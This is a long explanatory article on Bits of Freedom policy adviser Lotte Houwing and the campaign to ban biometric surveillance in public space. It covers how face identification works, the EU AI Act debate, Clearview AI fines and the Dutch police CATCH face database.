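# Lotte Houwing of Bits of Freedom on biometric surveillance and the EU AI Act

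## Lotte Houwing, Bits of Freedom and the terms of the debate

Lotte Houwing is a policy adviser at Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation. She argues for a ban on facial recognition and similar technology in public space, meaning streets, stations, shops and other places anyone can enter. The debate is about biometric data, which are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a face, gait or voice, that can identify a person. Much of the debate took place while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024.

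Houwing's views can be hard to tell from those of her employer, Bits of Freedom. She signed an opinion article in a data protection law journal in 2020 and a letter to the Dutch data protection authority in March 2024. But Bits of Freedom publishes many of its other texts on the subject as "we", and it has also joined the statements of larger coalitions. Its web page *Biometric surveillance*, for example, names no author and says that such mass surveillance has no place in the streets. Houwing may well agree with all of it, but the page gives the organisation's position.

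Houwing came to the subject through her research on the secret services. According to her profile at about:intel, a website on intelligence and surveillance, she has a background in philosophy and graduated cum laude from a research master's in law at the University of Groningen. There she studied the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, which sets out what the civilian service AIVD and the military service MIVD may do. At Bits of Freedom she leads the work on government surveillance. InfoconDB's speaker profile, *Lotte Houwing*, lists the secret services and biometric surveillance as her main subjects, though according to about:intel she publishes on the police side of her work only "when she finds time".

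Houwing's best-known success so far concerned bulk data rather than facial recognition. In July 2021 she filed a complaint for Bits of Freedom about five bulk datasets held by the Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD, large collections of data mostly about people whom the services were not investigating. In June 2022 the oversight body CTIVD (2022) issued a binding order to destroy the datasets, because the services had kept them beyond the legal limit of eighteen months. In November the CTIVD wrote to Houwing, in *De klacht van Bits of Freedom over het handelen van de AIVD* (2022), that the services had destroyed the great majority of the data. In July 2026 Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026) reported that the CTIVD had again found the services keeping bulk data for too long and using it for purposes that the law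 does not allow.

Houwing is still a policy adviser at Bits of Freedom. The organisation's staff page listed her in that post in May 2026, as did the page for its podcast episode *Nu ter consultatie* of 18 September 2026. In that episode she discussed the bill that would replace the 2017 act. The government had renamed it, rather late, as a law for the protection of national security. Houwing thought this was politically very clever because it would be hard to vote against a law with that name.

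### Bits of Freedom

Bits of Freedom was founded in 1999. It is a foundation, so it has no members, and its staff page lists fourteen people, four of them policy advisers. The organisation lobbies, campaigns and goes to court in the Netherlands and in Brussels. According to its *Annual report 2025*, it was a founding member of European Digital Rights (EDRi), the umbrella organisation of European digital rights groups. EDRi's texts come up often in the debate on biometrics.

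Bits of Freedom accepts no money from governments or Big Tech. It explains in its annual accounts, *Jaarrekening 2025* (2026), that it wants to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. This is a sensible rule for a group that files complaints against ministers and sues platforms. Its income in 2025 was €1,819,385, of which about 59% came from foundations and other non-profit organisations, 26% from individuals and 3% from companies. Project grants made up most of the rest.

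So foundations pay for most of the work, although Bits of Freedom's *Supporters & finances* counts 3,591 regular donors. The organisation's funding page names private donors as the source of most revenue, but that was not true in 2025, and the organisation expects the share from individuals to fall to 18% within five years. Nine non-profit funders have multi-year agreements with it, each worth between €30,000 and €400,000 a year. A funder at the top of that range would supply more than a fifth of the 2025 income, which is a real dependence, though not on the state or Big Tech.

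### How a computer identifies a face

Face identification starts with an image, for example from a street camera. The software finds a face in the image and converts it into a template, which *Remote biometric identification* (2023), EDRi's guide for lawmakers, describes as a numerical representation of the face. One can think of it as a long list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person should produce more similar lists than pictures of two different people.

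Next the software compares the new template with each template in a database and scores how similar the two faces are. Any score at or above a threshold the operator chose beforehand counts as a match. A person may then look at the two pictures to decide whether the match is correct, but there may be no human check.

The threshold matters because the scores never perfectly separate matches from non-matches. Bad light, an odd angle or ten years of ageing can lower the score for two pictures of the same person, while two strangers who look alike can score high. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, in which the system mistakes a stranger for someone in the database, but raising it makes the system miss more of the people it is supposed to find. No setting eliminates both errors, so choosing the threshold is as much a policy decision as an engineering one.

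Some systems don't give a yes-or-no answer. The Dutch police describe theirs, CATCH, in *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking*, a technical note from 2024. An expert loads the picture of an unknown person, the software encodes it, and the expert can correct the encoding, for instance if the software has misplaced the eyes. The software then compares the face with every face in the database and returns a list of the most similar ones. The police stress that this is neither a "hit" nor a "no hit", and that experts judge the list. Human review therefore matters more than it would with a threshold, because the list can look promising even when the right person is not in the database.

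### Verification and identification

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it also uses a face template, and hardly anyone wants to ban that. The phone performs verification, which means it compares one face with the owner's stored template to check that the person is the owner. Identification compares one face with many to find out who a person is. Engineers write the two as 1:1 and 1:n.

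This difference matters a good deal to EDRi. In verification the person usually knows what is happening and takes part in it, and the template can stay on their phone or in their passport's chip. Identification requires some form of database, usually controlled by somebody else, and the person only has to be present. *Beter beschermd tegen biometrie* (2021), an article from the Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society for the Dutch parliament, also treats the two differently. It mentions a trial at Schiphol airport in which travellers could verify their identity with their faces. It calls for a legal ban on using biometric data to identify people in public space, and for a licence requirement where verification may be appropriate.

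The distinction between verification and identification is less clear in practice. EDRi warns that some vendors sell identification as verification because it sounds less risky. It also accepts that using verification can be wrong where people are in no position to refuse, as at school or work, and that identification can be harmless, as with a lock that recognises the fingerprints of everyone in a household.

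Campaigners object most to *remote* biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually without their taking part, by comparing their biometric data with a database. EDRi judges whether a system is remote by whether people might not know about the scan and whether the system can scan more than one person, rather than by a set distance. In its airport example, a traveller who has registered her face at home steps up to a kiosk, which is not remote because it scans only her. If the airport instead hangs cameras from the ceiling to pick out everyone who has *not* registered, the system is remote because it scans the whole hall. Campaigners also use a wider term, biometric mass surveillance, for the untargeted or arbitrarily targeted use of biometric data to watch people in public space.

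### One man wanted, 50,000 people scanned

An example with invented numbers shows why the campaigners speak of mass surveillance even when the police are looking for a single person.

Suppose the police want to find one man and put a camera at the entrance of a station, where 50,000 people pass in a day. The software cannot know which of them is the man until it has made a template of each face and compared it with his. To look for one person, it scans 50,000. Suppose also that it wrongly matches one stranger in every 1,000, and that it recognises the man nine times out of ten when he does walk past. On a day when he comes to the station, the police can expect:

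- false matches: 49,999 × 0.001 ≈ 50
- correct matches: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

That makes about 51 alerts, of which about 50 point to the wrong person. The chance that an alert is right is 0.9 / 50.9, or just under 2%. On a day when the man stays at home, every alert is wrong. A salesman could still truthfully say that the system gives the right answer for 99.9% of strangers. Most alerts are wrong because the small error rate applies to a very large number of innocent people, while there is only one man to find.

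A longer watchlist makes this worse. If the police look for 20 people and the same error rate holds for each comparison, the software makes a million comparisons a day and produces about 1,000 false matches. EDRi also warns that misidentification becomes more likely as databases grow.

The police could raise the threshold. Here is the one-man search again with a stricter setting, also invented:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
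|---|---|---|
| People scanned per day | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Strangers wrongly matched | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| False matches per day | about 50 | about 5 |
| Chance of recognising the man if he passes | 90% | 70% |

The stricter setting falsely matches 45 fewer people a day but misses the man more often. Better software might improve both figures, but it would not change the first row. Houwing (2020) stresses this point in her signed opinion article. To keep the people on a watchlist out of a place, she writes, one has to scan and analyse every person, so the effects are untargeted even if the purpose is targeted. EDRi suggests that n:n, many to many, would be a more accurate label for remote identification than 1:n.

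One could reply that a scan does a passer-by very little harm if it finds no match and the system deletes it within a second. This partly answers the complaint about errors, since a person who never triggers an alert never gets stopped. It is a weaker answer to the worry that people behave differently when they know any camera might identify them.

### Live and afterwards

The station camera performs real-time identification, which is remote biometric identification done live or without significant delay. Post identification, or retrospective identification, is done later on recorded images, most often from security cameras.

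Police can do the second of these in quite different ways. They can run the software over a whole recording, of a demonstration for example, and it then makes a template of everybody in the footage, just as at the station. Or they can cut out the face of one unknown suspect and search a database with it. The software can then compare the suspect with the people in the database without making templates of the bystanders. The important question then is who ends up in the database, and for how long.

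EDRi regards the difference between real-time and post identification as largely technical, with no bearing on human rights. It thinks post identification can be worse, because an authority can search weeks or months of footage to find out where somebody went and whom they met. This seems right about journalists' sources, who are still exposed if they are identified a month later. But the two threaten people in somewhat different ways. A live match can lead the police to stop someone on the spot, while archived footage lets them investigate questions that nobody had thought of when it was recorded.

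### The law before the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act, two EU data protection laws from 2016 already applied to biometric surveillance. Which one governed a camera depended on who was using it and for what purpose.

Companies, shops, city councils and most other public bodies fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, with exceptions. One is explicit consent, which lets a phone lawfully use face recognition to unlock. Another is a substantial public interest, if it has a basis in EU or national law. Member states may add stricter conditions for biometric data.

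EDRi argues that consent cannot work in public space, because someone who needs to cross a square has no real way to refuse being filmed. This is hard to dispute, but it rules out only one of the exceptions. A government that wants facial recognition in a stadium can still try to pass a law that invokes the public interest. EDRi also complains that operators keep using the exceptions, and the room for interpretation around them, to install systems that amount to mass surveillance.

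The police fall under the Law Enforcement Directive when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 10 of the directive allows them to process biometric data for identification only where this is "strictly necessary" and there are appropriate safeguards for people's rights. One of three conditions must also hold: EU or national law authorises the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. Even if facial recognition would help to solve a case, it is not strictly necessary if the police could reach the same result by less intrusive means.

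Neither law covers the AIVD or the MIVD when they work on national security, which lies outside EU law. The Dutch act that Houwing studied in Groningen applies to that work.

EDRi says the directive's strict criteria already rule out some police uses in practice, but objects that the directive contains no clear prohibition. A test of strict necessity can stop a system only after a regulator or court has applied it to that system, and by then the cameras may have been running for years. EDRi therefore wanted the AI Act to ban remote biometric identification in public space outright, for the police and everyone else.

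## The case for a ban and the campaign for it, 2019 to 2022

In December 2019 Paula Hooyman, who was researching facial recognition at Bits of Freedom, tested whether software could recognise her on Dam Square in Amsterdam. A webcam streamed the square to YouTube day and night, in high quality and with a zoom that reached from one side to the other. She ran the whole test on the free trial of Rekognition, a service that Amazon offered to anyone with a credit card and that several American police forces used.

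Hooyman uploaded one picture of herself, taken from the internet. Rekognition located points on her face, such as the pupils and the tip of the chin, and estimated her age (22 to 34) and her mood (mostly happy, slightly anxious). She then walked into view of the webcam with a colleague. This was presumably Houwing, though *Amazon’s Rekognition shows its true colors* gives only the colleague's first name, Lotte. Hooyman's face measured 20 by 26 pixels in the webcam image, and the software matched it to her picture with a score of 90%. It correctly identified the colleague as a different person.

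The test showed how easy the technology is to use but not how reliable it is, because Hooyman compared one picture with two faces and did not check how often Rekognition would mistake other visitors for her. A stalker hardly needs that reliability, though, since he knows what his victim looks like and can discard the wrong matches. In *Reclaim your Face and the Streets*, Houwing (2022) warns that anyone with a little technical skill could build a tool to follow a partner, a child or an employee around the city. She wrote the piece under her own name, as a chapter of the open-access book *(Dis)Obedience in Digital Societies*, edited by Neuburg, Nestler and Quadflieg (2022).

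After the newspaper NRC covered the test, the owner of the webcam company said he had taken many of his live cameras offline and adjusted the zoom on Dam Square. Bits of Freedom welcomed this but pointed out that the company had known since at least 2012 that privacy law applied to live streams of recognisable people. The company had apparently kept streaming such footage for seven years. Such weak enforcement later became an important part of Houwing's case for a ban.

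### Four objections

Six months later, Houwing's *Stop the Creep of Biometric Surveillance Technology* (2020) gave four reasons for keeping such systems out of public space. The European Data Protection Law Review published it as a signed opinion, although she often writes "we".

Houwing first argues that people cannot opt out of biometric surveillance. They have to enter public space to take part in society, and they cannot leave their faces at home. Some countries even forbid them to cover their faces. In her chapter, Houwing distinguishes biometric cameras from ordinary security cameras, which people cannot opt out of either. An ordinary camera records what happens in a place, she writes, while a biometric one also records who was there and connects that person to existing files.

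Houwing also objects that police who use a station camera to find one person have to scan everybody. She adds that the databases tend to grow. According to a 2016 study she cites, police facial recognition databases already included half of all American adults, and the Dutch police's criminal database held 1.4 million people, about one in twelve citizens.

Houwing also calls the technology discriminatory by design. It makes more mistakes with women, transgender and non-binary people and people of colour, and in 2020 she thought it unclear whether this could be solved. Most of her argument would hold even without these errors. The purpose of such surveillance is to sort people in order to treat them differently, and she expects this to worsen inequality in an unequal society. Her 2022 chapter distinguishes technology that works equally well "ON everybody" from technology that works equally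 well "FOR everybody". If the police put most of their cameras in a poor neighbourhood, its residents are under more surveillance even if the software recognises everyone equally well.

Even trying to correct the errors can harm people. Houwing mentions reports that Google's contractors, who needed scans of darker skin for a new phone, went looking for homeless people of colour and offered them five-dollar coupons.

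Her last objection is that biometrics reduce people to data, or "walking barcodes". Some systems supposedly detect emotions or personality from a face, which she compares to physiognomy, the discredited belief that facial features reveal character. The barcode image is not very convincing on its own, since a passport number also turns a person into data and few people mind. Her chapter has a better example, a traveller's risk score. A score of 0.7 leaves room for doubt, but a border guard must either stop the traveller or let her through, so in practice he treats it as a 1 or a 0.

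### Moratorium, regulation or ban

In early 2020 many organisations were asking for a moratorium, a temporary halt to the technology's use until stated conditions are met. Bits of Freedom's *We need to be bolder*, published that January, argued against a moratorium. The text uses "we" throughout, but Houwing's 2022 chapter lists it under her name, and her signed opinion repeats several passages almost word for word.

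A moratorium is risky, on this view, because its conditions may be met. If campaigners object that the software is inaccurate, they lose their argument once engineers reduce the error rate to a level politicians accept. Houwing feared that this might be a technology "that becomes more dangerous, the better it works". During the halt, companies would lobby and look for customers, the public would get used to the idea, and citizens would tire of protesting.

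This is a political forecast and could be wrong. A moratorium also gives opponents time to organise, and it means the police have to argue for starting to use the technology, instead of campaigners having to argue for stopping it. Bits of Freedom's allies did not always share the worry. Italy's data protection authority adopted a moratorium on facial recognition in public space in April 2021, and Reclaim Your Face, the European campaign to which Bits of Freedom belongs, lists it among the campaign's successes in *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022).

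Houwing was even more sceptical of companies that stopped voluntarily. When IBM announced in 2020 that it would give up general-purpose facial recognition, EDRi asked which contracts it would end and what "general purpose" meant. Houwing reports that IBM answered none of the questions. She found it hard to see this, or Amazon's one-year halt on police use, as anything but a PR stunt. Bits of Freedom took a different but compatible view in May 2022, when it signed Reclaim Your Face's open letter *Members of the European Parliament* (2022), which cited the same companies' moratoriums as a sign that they knew how risky their systems were.

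Houwing worried that a new law permitting facial recognition in a few cases would give it a legal basis that a government could later widen. This is function creep, the use of a power, system or dataset for purposes other than the one it was introduced for. Houwing expected this to happen in two ways. The reach of a law limited to terrorism depends on whom the government calls a terrorist, and she cited non-violent British groups that ended up on a counter-terrorism list. Officials may also gain access to data that others collected, as Dutch authorities did when they combined databases to look for fraud. She saw the same danger in the police database CATCH, which she later criticised.

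The remaining option was a ban, and at first Houwing had doubts about that too. In January Bits of Freedom had written that European law leaves no room for facial recognition surveillance in public space, "Period." In its view, the law only needed to be enforced. In June Houwing still preferred enforcement, because it would show how much protection existing law could offer and strengthen that law for the future. She also worried that a call for new rules might suggest the current ones were unclear. A ban could have the same effect, because a police lawyer might ask why parliament needs to forbid the practice if it is already illegal.

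By then, Houwing no longer trusted enforcement to be enough. The Law Enforcement Directive lets national law authorise biometric processing that is strictly necessary. She doubted that anyone could write such a law for mass scanning, but she saw that others might disagree and that people would be left unprotected during a long process of trial and error. She also thought enforcement might be "the weakest link in the chain", and several member states were already using the technology. She concluded that an explicit ban "might be needed" to clarify and invigorate the existing law.

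This changed the legal route more than the aim, since the January text also called for a ban on facial recognition, but through existing laws. The change was incomplete, because Houwing's 2022 chapter demands an explicit ban but repeats the January sentence about enforcing existing regulation. A civil society letter of March 2021, published by Statewatch (2021), gives the practical reason for wanting both: public bodies and companies kept relying on GDPR exceptions, such as consent, and regulators did not stop them.

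### What if the software hardly ever erred?

A defender of facial recognition would probably begin with the search for a missing child, or for an attacker who has fled into the metro. Cameras might find them in minutes, with little harm to the other passengers. Houwing does not discuss such cases in her 2020 opinion, but in her chapter she replies that such a search cannot be targeted, because the software scans everyone. She is right, but this does not settle whether finding the child would justify scanning everyone.

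European law usually applies a proportionality test to such questions, under which a government may limit a right if the limit is necessary and its benefit justifies it. Grapperhaus, then the Dutch justice minister, took roughly this approach in his answers to parliament in December 2021. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Ginneken (D66)* (2021), he was open to further development of the technology if the legal framework was beyond doubt and all necessary safeguards were in place.

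Bits of Freedom wrote in January 2020 that no proportionality assessment could make face surveillance fair or just. EDRi put this in legal terms in *Ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2020), where it argued that such surveillance violates the essence of European rights and data protection law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to respect the essence of that right, however large the benefit. A permanent network of cameras that can identify everyone in a city might well fail that test, but a one-hour search for a missing child in a single station seems less likely to.

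Houwing has to rely mostly on function creep to argue against the narrowest uses. She writes that authorities often introduce surveillance as a pilot, and that it then tends to stay. This is a serious worry, because a city that has bought cameras to find missing children can also use them to look for shoplifters at little extra cost. Later parliaments can add exceptions to a ban too, but there would be no cameras ready for the next purpose.

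Much better software would weaken one part of her case. Take again the station where 50,000 people pass each day and the police are looking for one man. Suppose, with numbers that are again invented, that the software wrongly matches only one stranger in a million and recognises the man 99 times out of 100. The police can then expect:

- false matches per day: 49,999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.05
- false matches per year: 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18

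On a day when the man comes to the station, an alert is right about 95% of the time. If he comes only once a year, the police get about 18 false alerts that year and one correct one. But that is few enough for officers to check each alert carefully, which makes the complaint about errors much weaker.

The software would still make more than 18 million scans a year at that one station. Nobody could opt out, and the search would be as untargeted as before, so both objections would still apply. They would be stronger, because people could no longer hope the system would miss them. The objection about reducing people to data would also remain, because it never depended on accuracy.

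If errors became equally rare for everyone, the only part of the discrimination charge left would be the complaint about whom the police put on their lists and where they place their cameras. That complaint is fair, but it also applies to ordinary identity checks, so "by design" seems too strong. Houwing's remark about the dangers of better technology is right up to a point, but better technology is also more useful for finding a missing child, so accuracy alone cannot decide the matter for either side.

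### Reclaim Your Face

Houwing moved towards calling for an explicit ban while European groups were agreeing on one. In May 2020, EDRi published its demands in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020), which credited nine organisations and two individuals, including Houwing, as "instrumental" in the work. EDRi wanted governments to halt all biometric processing that could amount to mass surveillance in public space, disclose what they already used or planned, and drop any bills that would allow more of it. It also wanted the EU to stop funding such projects and, if necessary, take member states to court.

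The paper allowed for targeted identity checks under clear laws. By then, at least 15 European countries had experimented with technology that, according to the paper, led to mass surveillance. The paper came out in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments were considering many kinds of apps and health checks. "Surveillance is not a medicine," Houwing said in EDRi's announcement.

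In November 2020 Bits of Freedom, EDRi and five other groups launched Reclaim Your Face, a public campaign for the ban. Its main tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition to the European Commission. If a million EU citizens sign, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, the Commission must meet the organisers and formally explain whether it will act. The initiative was registered on 7 January 2021, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*. Reuters (2021) reported that signature collection began on 17 February.

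Collection ended on 1 August 2022 with 78,092 signatures, the total given in Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?*. This was less than 8% of the million required. More than a third came from Germany. The initiative had passed 61,000 by October 2021, so it gained at most about 17,000 in its last ten months.

Reclaim Your Face blamed part of the shortfall on its refusal to use targeted advertising on social media. It said that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and that all six had used such advertising. It would have been odd for a campaign against tracking to use advertisements that depend on it. Still, this choice can hardly explain the whole shortfall, since the initiative reached only 8% of its target.

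The campaign preferred to judge itself by its political influence. It quoted an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, who called the petition the "most politically powerful ECI ever". The claim has some support. In June 2021 the EU's data protection supervisor and the board of national regulators called for a ban, and in October the European Parliament voted for one in a non-binding resolution. Campaign members had lobbied for that vote. But data protection regulators had their own reasons to dislike mass scanning, and it is impossible to say how much the petition added.

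### Clearview AI and PimEyes

The campaigners also challenged companies that need no cameras of their own. Clearview AI, a New York firm, copied photos from the internet to build a database of faces, which held three billion images when Houwing described it in her chapter. A police officer can photograph a stranger, upload the picture and receive other photos of that person with links to where they appeared. PimEyes offers a similar face search to the public. Such services make every photo online part of a watchlist, including photos of people the police have never suspected of anything.

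In the Netherlands the dispute was about whether the police had used Clearview. The government told parliament in September 2021 that real-time facial recognition was not used for surveillance in the country. It then changed its answer to say that the police gave no permission for such use in public space. Bits of Freedom published an article asking whether the police had something to hide, and the MP Van Ginneken asked Grapperhaus about the change. He said the first answer had been too broad, since passport gates at Schiphol and mobile phones also recognise faces in real time.

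The minister, Grapperhaus, answered that using Clearview would be unlawful and contrary to fundamental rights, and that the police did not use it in their work. But he could not rule out that an individual officer had visited the website and run searches, because a large organisation cannot watch its staff all the time. He pointed to an internal rule that required a legal and ethical review before the police adopted any facial recognition other than CATCH. That rule covers what the organisation buys, so it would not stop an officer from using a trial account. Grapperhaus also knew of reports that police in Belgium, Finland and Sweden had used facial recognition despite first denying it.

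Groups in several countries tried to stop Clearview with the GDPR. Reclaim Your Face reported that complaints in May 2021 led to fines of €20 million each in Italy and Greece the following year. In July 2022 Houwing spoke about Clearview and PimEyes at a Dutch hacker camp. The talk's description, *Reclaiming our faces* (kantorkel, Houwing and e-punc, 2022), is much gloomier about existing law than Bits of Freedom had been in January 2020. The speakers wrote that the data protection authorities had done nothing for a long time and that it had become clear that the GDPR "does not protect against biometric surveillance".

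In Adessium Foundation's *With a single click, users can see every photo of the person*, Houwing later described a face search company. She did not name it, but the description fits Clearview. She had requested her own data and found her photos in the company's database. In 2024 Bits of Freedom discovered that the company was offering its service on the Dutch market and that somebody in the country was using it. Bits of Freedom reported this to the Dutch data protection authority.

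The authority fined Clearview €30.5 million on 16 May 2024 for processing biometric data without a proper legal basis, among other violations. Its four orders also in effect required the company to end its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). A case of this size normally takes longer than a few months, so Houwing's report is unlikely to have started it, though it may have helped.

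Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost the right to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). Its chief legal officer called the fine unlawful and unenforceable, and he may be right that it is unenforceable. Fortune (2024) noted that after an earlier French fine, Clearview's head had argued that EU privacy law did not apply to the firm and that it had no customers or offices in France. In an August 2025 update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2024), Werner wrote that Clearview had still not paid by mid-2025 and that an additional penalty of €5.1 million was accruing.

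The Clearview case supports Houwing's fear that enforcement is the weak point, but it also casts doubt on the idea that an explicit ban would solve the problem. A Dutch regulator that cannot collect a fine under the GDPR will have the same difficulty under any other European law, including the AI Act's later ban on scraping faces from the internet. Houwing's suggestion to pursue Clearview's customers was more promising, because Dutch companies and police forces that use the service are based in the Netherlands, where the regulator can act against them. In 2024 the regulator warned that Dutch organisations may not use Clearview.

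## The Dutch police and the CATCH face database, 2016 to 2026

The Dutch police have had their own facial recognition system, CATCH, since 2016, so they can identify people without Clearview. CATCH can search two databases, one of suspects and convicted people and the other of millions of foreign nationals whom the police do not suspect of anything.

### From the crime image to a name

Suppose a camera films a man withdrawing money with a stolen bank card. A detective sends the image to the police's Centre for Biometrics, whose experts are the only people with access to CATCH. According to the police's annual figures, *Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023*, an expert then decides whether the image is good enough to search with. If it is, CATCH lists the most similar faces in the criminal database, and the expert goes through the list by eye.

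If she thinks one of the faces may be the man's, two other experts compare the two pictures independently. They look at the shape of the nose, lips, ears and eye sockets, and at details such as wrinkles. If they disagree, the police report the more cautious conclusion. According to *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the experts do not know which case they are working on. The detective receives the result only as a lead and has to look for further evidence.

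This is a fairly careful procedure, and unlike a live camera, it does not scan bystanders. Security Management's *Politie spoort verdachten op gezichtsherkenning* reported that the police may not simply run pictures of groups through the database. The procedure therefore mainly affects the privacy of people in the database.

The CATCH database holds photos of people arrested for or convicted of an offence that carries a prison sentence of four years or more. David van Weel, then justice minister, gave this definition in December 2024, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kathmann, Lahlah en Mutluer* (2024). The police's entry in the Algorithm Register also mentions suspects who were not prosecuted. Yet the police are supposed to delete photos of people who are acquitted or no longer suspects, as DutchNews.nl (2021) explained when the police were cleaning up the database. They had evidently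 fallen behind, as Security Management's *Duizenden mensen onterecht in gezichtendatabase politie* reports that the police acknowledged serious doubts about whether tens of thousands of people belonged there.

### Fewer people on file, more matches

The criminal database held 1.4 million people when Houwing wrote her opinion article in early 2020. *Jaarcijfers 2021* lists 1,579,149 people in December 2021, and *Jaarcijfers 2022* lists 1,624,117 a year later. By December 2023, the police count had fallen to 868,900.

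The annual figures come with no explanation for this fall of almost half. The obvious explanation is a large clean-up, but the police may also have changed how they count. In February 2023 a member of parliament was already using a figure of 1.2 million, which is hard to reconcile with the police's own number from two months earlier.

Over the same period the police used CATCH more often and recognised more people. These are the figures for Dutch investigations:

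| Year | Images submitted | Good enough to search | Recognised | Share of searches | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,046 | 843 | 112 | 13% | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,320 | 913 | 104 | 11% | 8% |
| 2022 | 1,098 | 631 | 130 | 21% | 12% |
| 2023 | 1,693 | 1,033 | 424 | 41% | 25% |
| 2024 | 2,022 | 884 | 499 | 56% | 25% |

Searches run on behalf of foreign police forces succeed much less often, perhaps because a suspect in a foreign case is less likely to have a Dutch police record. In 2023 these searches produced eight recognitions from 160 images.

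The police credit a new algorithm for the results of 2024, according to Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*. That can only be part of the explanation, because the share of successful searches had already doubled in 2023 and the algorithm only came into use at the end of that year. The experts also rejected 56% of the images in 2024, up from 39% in 2023. In both years, about a quarter of all the images that detectives submitted led to a recognition.

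### "A textbook example of disproportionality"

In a 2022 speech at the European Parliament, Bits of Freedom used CATCH as its main example in arguing for a ban that covered identification after the fact as well as live cameras. It published the speech as *A limited ban on biometric surveillance undermines its own potential* without naming the speaker, so the argument is the organisation's and not necessarily Houwing's.

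The speaker said that the police conducted around 1,000 searches a year and found a match in about 10% of cases. Beyond that, the police could not show how far CATCH helped their investigations, or whether they could have identified the same people by less intrusive means. They kept the faces of more than 1.5 million people. The speaker called this "a textbook example of disproportionality".

The numbers were about right at the time, although they count images submitted, including some that the experts reject before any search. They are now out of date, and a campaigner who still quoted the 10% would be misleading people. In 2021 the police made one recognition for every 15,000 people in the criminal database, and in 2023 one for every 2,000. By this rough measure, the system became about seven times more productive in two years.

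The complaint about missing evidence has held up much better. The police publish how many people they recognise, but not how many of those recognitions helped to solve a case. In 2024 members of parliament asked how many people the police arrest or question each year because of a false match. Van Weel replied with the number of recognitions and gave no figure for mistakes. The annual figures also don't show how often a fingerprint or a public appeal would have worked as well.

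The police have a reasonable case for using CATCH. Detectives often have few leads, an unknown suspect has often committed offences before, and nobody can compare hundreds of thousands of faces by hand. The police use it for murder, terrorism and sexual offences, but also for burglary and bank card fraud. Recognising a suspect can justify far more intrusion on privacy in a murder case than in a stolen card case, but the published totals do not separate recognitions by type of case.

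The speech showed that the police had not proved CATCH to be proportionate, though it did not prove that CATCH was disproportionate. The criticism is still serious because European law allows the police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. Parliament would learn more from results for each type of crime than from another rise in the match rate.

### Eight million photographs of foreign nationals

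The proportionality argument is strongest against the other database. In February 2023 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that the database held 8 million photographs of at least 6.5 million people from outside the EU, according to NL Times' *Millions of passport photos of innocent foreigners in face database*. These people had come to the Netherlands to study, work, live with a partner or ask for asylum. The 2022 speech mentions 6.5 million "pictures" in this database, probably by mistake, since RTL gives that number for people.

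Immigration authorities use photographs to establish the identity of foreign nationals, who have to provide one for a residence permit, for example. After the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, the government decided to make all these photographs available for criminal investigations as well. CATCH cannot search the immigration register because the register contains no face templates. The police therefore received a copy of every photograph, with details such as name, date of birth and nationality, and added the templates themselves. The people concerned were not told. Houwing had warned of function creep, in which data collected for one purpose is used for another, and this is a clear case of it.

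The rules for searching the copy are much stricter than those for the criminal database. A public prosecutor needs written authorisation from an examining magistrate, and the offence must be serious enough for pre-trial detention. There must also be either a reasonable suspicion that the suspect is a foreign national or an investigation that has reached a dead end or needs a quick result. The law set these conditions for fingerprints only, but the police applied them to faces too. In 2022 they searched the copy twice.

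Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, the justice minister in 2023, saw this restraint as a point in the system's favour. She said in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* that the Aliens Act explicitly allowed the authorities to give both faces and fingerprints to the police. She also stressed that the database belonged to her ministry and was not a database of suspects, and that foreign nationals entered the criminal justice system only when the police identified them as suspects.

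Evelien Brouwer, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, objected in the university's *Expats, asylum seekers and foreign students in biometric police database* that the police were borrowing the rules for fingerprints because no specific rules existed for faces. She also thought the database discriminated by nationality, and expected outrage if the police ever stored the faces of all Dutch citizens. The Dutch data protection authority had already complained in 2020 that the conditions for using the photographs were unclear.

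The defence became more difficult on 26 January 2023, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in a Bulgarian case that the police may not systematically record the biometric and genetic data of every person accused of an offence. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius answered in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Mutluer (PvdA)* (2023) that the ruling did not apply because it interpreted the Law Enforcement Directive, whereas a database without suspects fell under the GDPR.

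This defence was odd, because if the police may not keep the biometrics of all suspects, one would not expect the state to have more freedom with those of people nobody suspects. The GDPR also has a rule against using data for a new purpose without consent or a clear law.

In October 2025 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, told it to explain the legal basis of the database, justify the need for it and set retention periods by law. The Council said the government should change or stop the system if it could not do so.

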